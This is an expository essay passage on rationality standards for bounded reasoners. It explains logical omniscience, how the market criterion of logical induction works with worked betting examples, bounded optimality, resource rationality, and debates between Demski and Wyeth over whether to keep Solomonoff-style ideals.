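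Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring took the opposite approach in 2012 and removed the boundary completely. In their most extreme model, the agent is a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the world, and the world can change those bits like any others. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. They prefer reflective AIXI, though they acknowledge that it is unclear how such an agent would treat its own self-improvement.

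## Logical omniscience: replacing the ideal with a bounded standard

An agent that has to judge a successor or an opponent often can't repeat the other's calculations, so it needs credences about their results. The probability axioms don't allow uncertainty about those results, because they assume that a coherent agent is certain of everything that logic settles, which is called logical omniscience. Philosophers spent decades trying to weaken this assumption. Logical induction, the most developed answer so far, instead replaces it with a standard that a computer program can fully meet.

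### A distant digit of π

Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π, and knows no shortcut, will sensibly give each of the ten possible values a credence of 1/10.

The axioms forbid a credence of 1/10 that the digit is a 7, because they require an agent to be at least as sure of a claim as of anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any premise, including 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent agent must then be as sure of this as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to the opposite claim, and the credence must be 0. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

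Someone who knows a computer's program can still be unsure what it will output, for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss they didn't see, in which case no amount of thought will help. Or they may know the input but not have had time to work out the result. Bayes' theorem describes how to learn about the coin, but not how someone's beliefs should change as they work out the result.

This makes the Dutch book argument look weaker. Suppose the digit is not a 7, and a bookmaker who has looked it up sells our reasoner a $0.10 ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. She is certain to lose, since no consistent set of facts makes the ticket pay. But she loses because the bookmaker knows something she doesn't, as she would if he already knew the result of a horse race. Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that, under de Finetti's version of the argument, anyone ignorant of a single logical fact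 is irrational.

### Weakening the axioms

An obvious remedy is to apply the axioms only to the logic that the agent already knows. In Ian Hacking's 1967 version, the fact that one claim implies another constrains the agent's credences only once the agent knows about the implication. This permits a credence of 1/10 in the claim about π, but it also permits 0.99, because the agent hasn't proved anything that rules that out.

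Daniel Garber approached the problem in 1983 through a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. When Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounted for the difference, physicists took this as strong support for his theory. A perfect Bayesian could not have done so, because it would have considered every possible theory from the start and taken Mercury's orbit into account in 1859. Einstein had discovered a logical fact, that his theory implied the known shift. Garber therefore treated "this theory implies that observation" as a separate claim with its own credence, which a scientist could raise after finding the derivation.

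Garber's scientist must still know every truth that depends only on words like "and", "or" and "not", and recognising those truths is already intractable in general. Eells found flaws in both proposals. More importantly, neither gave a method for choosing credences about logical relationships that someone suspects but has not proved, as with an open conjecture.

Haim Gaifman suggested in 1964 that a reasoner's credence in a general claim should approach 1 as it checks more and more cases. But Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no program can even approximate credences that have this property, satisfy a weak form of coherence, and avoid certainty about unproved claims.

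### Credences as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues kept the Dutch book argument but limited the bookmaker. Each day, a reasoner sets a price for every mathematical claim. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of $0.30 represents a credence of 0.3. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. On day n, it might publish every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

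A trader is a program that sees the prices up to and including today's and issues orders to buy and sell. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. To value a trader's holdings, we consider every plausible world, meaning every way of labelling claims true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if, over all days and all plausible worlds, its net worth

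- never falls below some fixed amount, and
- has no upper limit.

A series of prices is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is $0.50 every day, and the proof appears on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has spent $4.50 by day 9 and could, in the worst plausible world, lose all of it. From day 10 every share is worth $1, so the trader is $5 ahead that day and gains another $0.50 each day after. Its profit grows without limit while its possible loss never exceeds $4.50, so a logical inductor can't keep this price.

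Traders can also profit from claims that nobody ever settles. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but never proves A or B individually. A trader buys ten shares of A at $0.20 and ten of B at $0.30, for $5 in total. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat this forever, without estimating how likely A or B is or interpreting either claim. Trades like this push the prices towards coherence.

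### Betting on the digits of π

To see how the criterion produces a credence of 1/10, take an endless series of claims, each stating that a particular digit of π is a 7. The positions of the digits increase so fast that nobody can calculate the digit in the nth claim by day n. Suppose that one claim in ten is true and the market prices each at $0.30.

A trader sells a share of each claim for $0.30 and has to pay out $1 one time in ten. The payout costs $0.10 per share on average, so the trader gains an average of $0.20 per share. After 100 of these claims have been settled, it has taken in $30 and paid out about $10.

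But this trader's possible losses have no limit. Each digit takes longer to calculate than the last, so unsettled claims pile up. With 1,000 sales outstanding, in one plausible world all 1,000 digits are 7s and the trader owes $700 more than it received. The trader in Garrabrant and colleagues' proof therefore never has more than one share's worth of unsettled sales. It may wait an extremely long time between trades, but the criterion doesn't depend on how long a profit takes. As long as the price keeps returning to $0.30, the profit grows without limit, so the price must eventually fall.

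The same argument works for any price that keeps exceeding $0.10 by a fixed margin, and a trader that buys will exploit prices that are too low. The price of the nth claim on day n therefore approaches $0.10 as n grows. Each claim's price moves to $0 or $1 later, when someone works out the digit.

The theorem assumes that the digits look random to the traders. That is, no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite subset of the claims in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. The cautious trader relies on this assumption because it sells only some of the claims. If such a rule existed, a trader could use it to make money, and the prices would come to reflect the pattern.

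Good credences can still look badly calibrated if the claims are strongly correlated. Suppose that one unpredictable digit decides the first claim, another decides the next 10, and others decide the next 100 and the next 1,000. A credence of 0.5 in each claim is reasonable. But the last 1,000 claims are either all true or all false, so the proportion of true claims among all 1,111 is either above 90% or below 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues can therefore guarantee ordinary calibration only where the proportion of true claims converges.

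### Finding the prices

The market has to set prices that account for how traders will react to them. For example, the claim "this claim's price today is below $0.50" is true if the price is below $0.50, so traders should buy. If the price is $0.50 or more, the claim is false and they should sell. A trader that switches abruptly from buying to selling at $0.50 would leave the market with no stable price.

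Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this paradox by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys ten shares at $0.45 and sells ten at $0.55 must do neither at some price in between. In effect, traders respond to prices with limited precision. Reflective oracles avoid a similar paradox by answering some questions at random.

The algorithm then works as follows each day:

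1. It takes the first n programs from a list of all efficiently computable traders and runs each with every possible whole-dollar budget. It scales down any trade that could cost more than the budget.
2. It merges these into one large trader, in which the kth program with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 2^(−k−b).
3. It searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars that day, whatever the truth turns out to be.

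Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. At an exact fixed point, the merged trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost $0, so it can't profit. The algorithm finds a close enough approximation by trying one set of prices after another.

The merged trader's total gain is less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, that trader's profit would be unlimited, and the merged trader would receive a fixed fraction of it. The budgets limit the other traders' combined weighted losses to $2, so the merged trader's profit would also be unlimited. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no single trader can exploit the market.

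### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of every claim converges. If a price kept swinging between $0.40 and $0.60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. They also proved that the limiting prices are coherent, with every theorem priced at $1 and every contradiction at $0.

A simpler program could achieve the correct limit for theorems by pricing every claim at $0 until a proof appears, but a logical inductor also recognises patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. The only way to prove it for a given input is to run the program, and the run for the nth input may finish long after day n. The price on day n of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" still tends to $1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come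 to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

Logical inductors also develop accurate credences about their own current prices, and they learn to trust their future prices more than their present ones. Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that people had wanted from such a reasoner. They designed the algorithm to have two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow.

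The inductor lacks the property Gaifman wanted. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true but unprovable in the system the market uses, its price will stay a fixed distance below $1, however many even numbers the deductive process checks. This also keeps the inductor from becoming certain of something it can't prove.

### No guarantees for any particular day

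The main weakness of these results is that they all concern the long run. A logical inductor remains one even if we change its prices for the first billion days, for instance by valuing "1 + 1 = 2" at one cent. This is because traders can make only a limited profit from the change, and the criterion forbids only unlimited profit.

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that there is no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any theorem and any margin and give a deadline after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. We could then find out whether any claim is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a day when the price is outside some margin even though the program's deadline for that margin has passed. If the claim is a theorem, the first search succeeds. Otherwise, its price stays a fixed distance below $1,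 so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide in general which claims are theorems of arithmetic, so the program that sets the deadlines can't exist.

*Logical Induction* gives no definite running time for its algorithm, because the running time depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries prices. The paper calls the runtime "abysmal" and says that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory doesn't yet provide upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do or useful estimates of how much computation it needs for a given task.

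The traders' time limit is also fairly arbitrary. According to the post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, if we look at an ordinary logical inductor only on days spaced further and further apart, we get one that also resists traders with exponentially growing running times. This makes sense because the framework measures a trader's time against the day number, so skipping days gives the traders more time before the next one. The criterion distinguishes bounded traders from unbounded ones, but doesn't correspond to any particular machine.

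### When the ideal fades into the background

Logical induction grew out of an attempt to approximate an ideal. In 2012 Demski proposed a prior over mathematical claims, much as Solomonoff had proposed one over programs. The ideal prior draws claims at random and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. No program can always recognise an inconsistency, but a program can approximate the prior by removing claims as it finds contradictions. Demski chose this prior because he thought a standard of rationality should at least be possible to approximate.

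Scott Garrabrant and Benya Fallenstein then modified the prior and noticed that the approximation itself had a desirable property. Researchers began to study which properties a good series of approximations should have and eventually arrived at the market criterion. A logical inductor still converges to a coherent set of credences somewhat like the modified prior, but this limit plays a minor role in the theory.

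This history led Demski to want principles of rationality that a bounded agent can fully satisfy. Many people treat perfect rationality like Carnot's ideal heat engine, which nobody can build but which sets an upper limit on the efficiency of real engines. Demski finds this view useful, but an agent can't simply move closer to an ideal it can't calculate, and copying part of an ideal policy may make things worse. He argues that once theorists have a really good account of approximation, the ideal sometimes "fades into the background".

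Demski compares this with computer science, where an "optimal" sorting algorithm is one that people can run. A standard for bounded agents should also help with inconsistencies they notice in themselves. Suppose someone values an event at 4.2, then considers the two mutually exclusive ways it could happen and finds that they contribute 1.1 and 3.4, or 4.5 in total. Coherence requires the figures to match but doesn't specify which one to change. Most people would trust the more detailed estimate, and he wants a theory that explains when they are right to.

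Demski's other example comes from game theory. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road will pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Both arrangements are Nash equilibria, and knowing that the other driver is rational doesn't help either driver choose between them. Game theorists have tried to solve this by adding conditions that rule out some equilibria, but Demski isn't convinced by the proposals that always leave exactly one equilibrium.

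We can instead ask what the drivers could learn from experience. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that if players in a repeated game make calibrated forecasts of one another's actions and respond optimally to those forecasts, their play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, the players can coordinate through a signal, such as a traffic light, and nobody gains by ignoring it. A learning rule also gives a player a way to choose actions from the first day, before play reaches equilibrium. Demski therefore regards the learning rules as more fundamental than the equilibrium. If no feasible rule led to an equilibrium, he would trust that equilibrium less as a standard of rationality.

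Demski also gives a counterexample to the idea that the ideal always fades. The complete class theorems start with an agent that accepts every change that leaves it better off in some possible state of the world and worse off in none. Under suitable conditions, an agent that has made all such changes acts as if it has credences and maximises expected utility. Theorists still can't forget about credences and think only about these changes, because such changes are rare. Someone who takes an umbrella, for example, will be better off if it rains and worse off if it doesn't, so she has to judge how likely rain is. Demski concludes that probability remains useful to a bounded agent.

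These examples show that the ideal can become less important, but not how often this happens. Logical induction still uses the ideal. Its definition of a good reasoner doesn't require coherence, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a reasoner's prices are coherent in the limit, and they use this result to justify calling the prices probabilities.

### Choosing the best program for a machine

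Other theorists have set standards for finite machines directly. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian evaluated programs instead of decisions. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine and class of environments if no other program that can run on that machine achieves higher expected utility in those environments.

Suppose a sorting machine receives one letter a second and discards any it doesn't have time to read. Program A takes two seconds per letter and reads 99% of addresses correctly. Program B takes one second and reads 90% correctly. Program B is better because A has time to read only half the letters. On a machine twice as fast, A could read every letter and would be better. The bounded standard doesn't require any single decision to be ideal, and a faster machine may need a quite different program.

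Russell and Subramanian contrast bounded optimality with calculative rationality, which requires only that a program eventually return the decision that would have been perfectly rational when it started computing. Exhaustive search in chess meets that requirement, even though it would finish long after the game had ended. They suspected, but had not proved, that the simple designs that satisfy calculative rationality may be poor starting points for designing bounded-optimal agents. If they are right, this weakens much of the case for solving the unbounded problem first.

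Exact bounded optimality is hard to achieve, so there is also a weaker, asymptotic version. A program meets it if, when run on a machine k times faster, it does at least as well as the best program on the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments. The same k must work however complex the environments become.

A program that doesn't know its deadline can run a version of itself designed for a one-second deadline, then versions for 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, always keeping its last finished answer. If the last version to finish was designed for b seconds, the deadline T came before the 2b-second version finished. T was therefore less than 1 + 2 + … + 2b, or 4b − 1 seconds, so b was more than T/4. A machine four times faster is enough to make up for not knowing the deadline, provided that versions designed for longer deadlines give better answers.

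Psychologists use a related standard, resource rationality, to explain human thinking. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths describe people as choosing mental strategies that give the best results after subtracting the cost of the time and effort. Suppose that a right answer is worth $1, and that someone can recall examples which each point to the right answer 70% of the time. She goes with the majority. If each example costs her $0.03 of effort, her results are:

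| Examples recalled | Chance of being right | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | $0.67 |
| 3 | 78% | $0.69 |
| 5 | 84% | $0.69 |
| 7 | 87% | $0.66 |

Three examples give a slightly higher value than five, so she should stop at three and accept being wrong more than a fifth of the time. An experimenter who ignored the costs would call this a bias. But psychologists usually can't measure the costs directly, and a theorist who is free to choose them can make many kinds of mistake look rational.

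### Who finds the best program?

One objection to these standards is that they move the unbounded problem to the search for the best program or strategy. A 1,000-bit program takes up only as much space as 125 typed characters, but there are about 10³⁰¹ such programs, and testing them all to find the best would be as hopeless as playing perfect chess by exhaustive search. A person who tries to calculate the best mental strategy for a problem also has to spend time on that calculation.

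One reply is that the agent doesn't have to do the search, because a designer can do it once in advance, or evolution or training can do it gradually. This answers the objection that bounded optimality is an impossible standard for the agent to meet. But the designer is also bounded, and may not find the best program, or recognise it if they do. The designer also needs to know which environments the agent will face and how often, since V is an average over them.

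In the comments on Demski's essay, one reader suggested that an ideal agent could rank all the programs a limited person might become. Another replied that this would be of little use to a bounded agent without advice on how to approximate it.

The objection is strongest against a demand for the single best program. Russell and Subramanian constructed provably optimal agents by considering only simple kinds of machine, and the asymptotic standard lets a designer ignore a constant factor, as the usual definition of an optimal sorting algorithm does. Logical induction avoids the objection because Garrabrant and colleagues wrote down an algorithm that meets its standard. But the standard does this by requiring nothing of the algorithm on any particular day, whereas bounded optimality concerns how well a program does on a real machine. Nobody yet has a general standard that sets useful requirements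 for a finite machine and comes with a practical method for meeting them.

### From credences to decisions

Logical induction also doesn't direct a reasoner's effort towards the questions that matter for a decision, and it doesn't guarantee good reasoning about what would follow if a false statement were true. An agent needs such reasoning to compare its options, because it has to consider what would happen if it took an action that, as a matter of logic, its program will not take. Mathematicians handled a similar question well when they worked out what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, before Andrew Wiles proved it true. A logical inductor might also handle such questions well, but Garrabrant and colleagues couldn't prove that it would.

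*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) sets a standard for choices directly. The agent faces a series of decisions and considers hypotheses that each recommend an option and predict a reward. Roughly, the agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations yield the high rewards they predict.

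Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a certain $0.05 and a ticket that pays $1 if a distant digit of π, different each time, is a 7. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and predicts an average payoff of at least $0.60. The agent buys tickets, receives about $0.10 on average, and stops relying on that hypothesis. Another hypothesis recommends the ticket and predicts at least $0.09, which matches the results. The agent therefore learns to buy the ticket without needing to assign a probability to any claim about π.

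Oesterheld and colleagues point out that logical omniscience leads to contradictions when an agent's environment can contain a description of the agent, as in games where the other players predict what it will do. Their agent avoids these contradictions because it judges options by the results of trying them. They also prove a folk theorem, a result about which strategies such agents can settle on when they play against one another. Folk theorems typically allow many outcomes, usually including steady cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because it gives both players more than either could secure alone. If this theorem does too, the standard allows cooperation but doesn't require it.

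Repeated testing is also risky. An agent that must keep trying every hypothesis will sometimes follow very bad advice, which is acceptable only if no single mistake does permanent damage. This standard doesn't guarantee anything by a given date either, because "infinitely often" sets no limit on how long the agent may take to discover good advice.

### Wyeth's case for keeping Solomonoff induction

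Cole Wyeth agrees with Demski that Solomonoff induction is probably an unrealistic model of bounded reasoning because it leaves out uncertainty about logic, but he doesn't think this is a reason to abandon it. Any practical approximation will have to deal with limited computation somehow, and the ideal remains valuable as the point it approaches. He also doubts that how early superintelligent systems handle their limits will matter much for understanding their important properties, except perhaps when they build successors. Nobody can yet predict what form such reasoners will take. He likes logical induction but isn't convinced that it will last.

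Wyeth also worries that researchers studying the foundations of agency keep inventing separate frameworks. Most of these researchers know at least a little about AIXI and Solomonoff's theory, so he thinks results stated in those terms are more likely to build on one another.

Solomonoff induction and logical induction are more alike than the contrast between an ideal and a bounded standard suggests. Solomonoff induction becomes computable if we limit its programs' resources, and logical induction becomes uncomputable if we remove the limits on its traders. Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm with Solomonoff's rather than with any practical method. Both combine a vast number of simple programs and give more influence to those that succeed. But each program in Solomonoff's mixture has to predict the whole sequence of observations, while a trader can profit from one small fact,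 such as that a claim and its negation can't both be true.

Wyeth's position is more persuasive for predicting observations than for reasoning about logic. An agent with limited time that wants to forecast a camera's images can treat Solomonoff's predictor as a target, although it may never know how close it is. If the agent instead wants to know what a long calculation will output, an ideal agent with unlimited computation would do the calculation and get the right answer. The ideal agent would therefore have no credence of 1/10 for the limited agent to approximate before it knows the answer.
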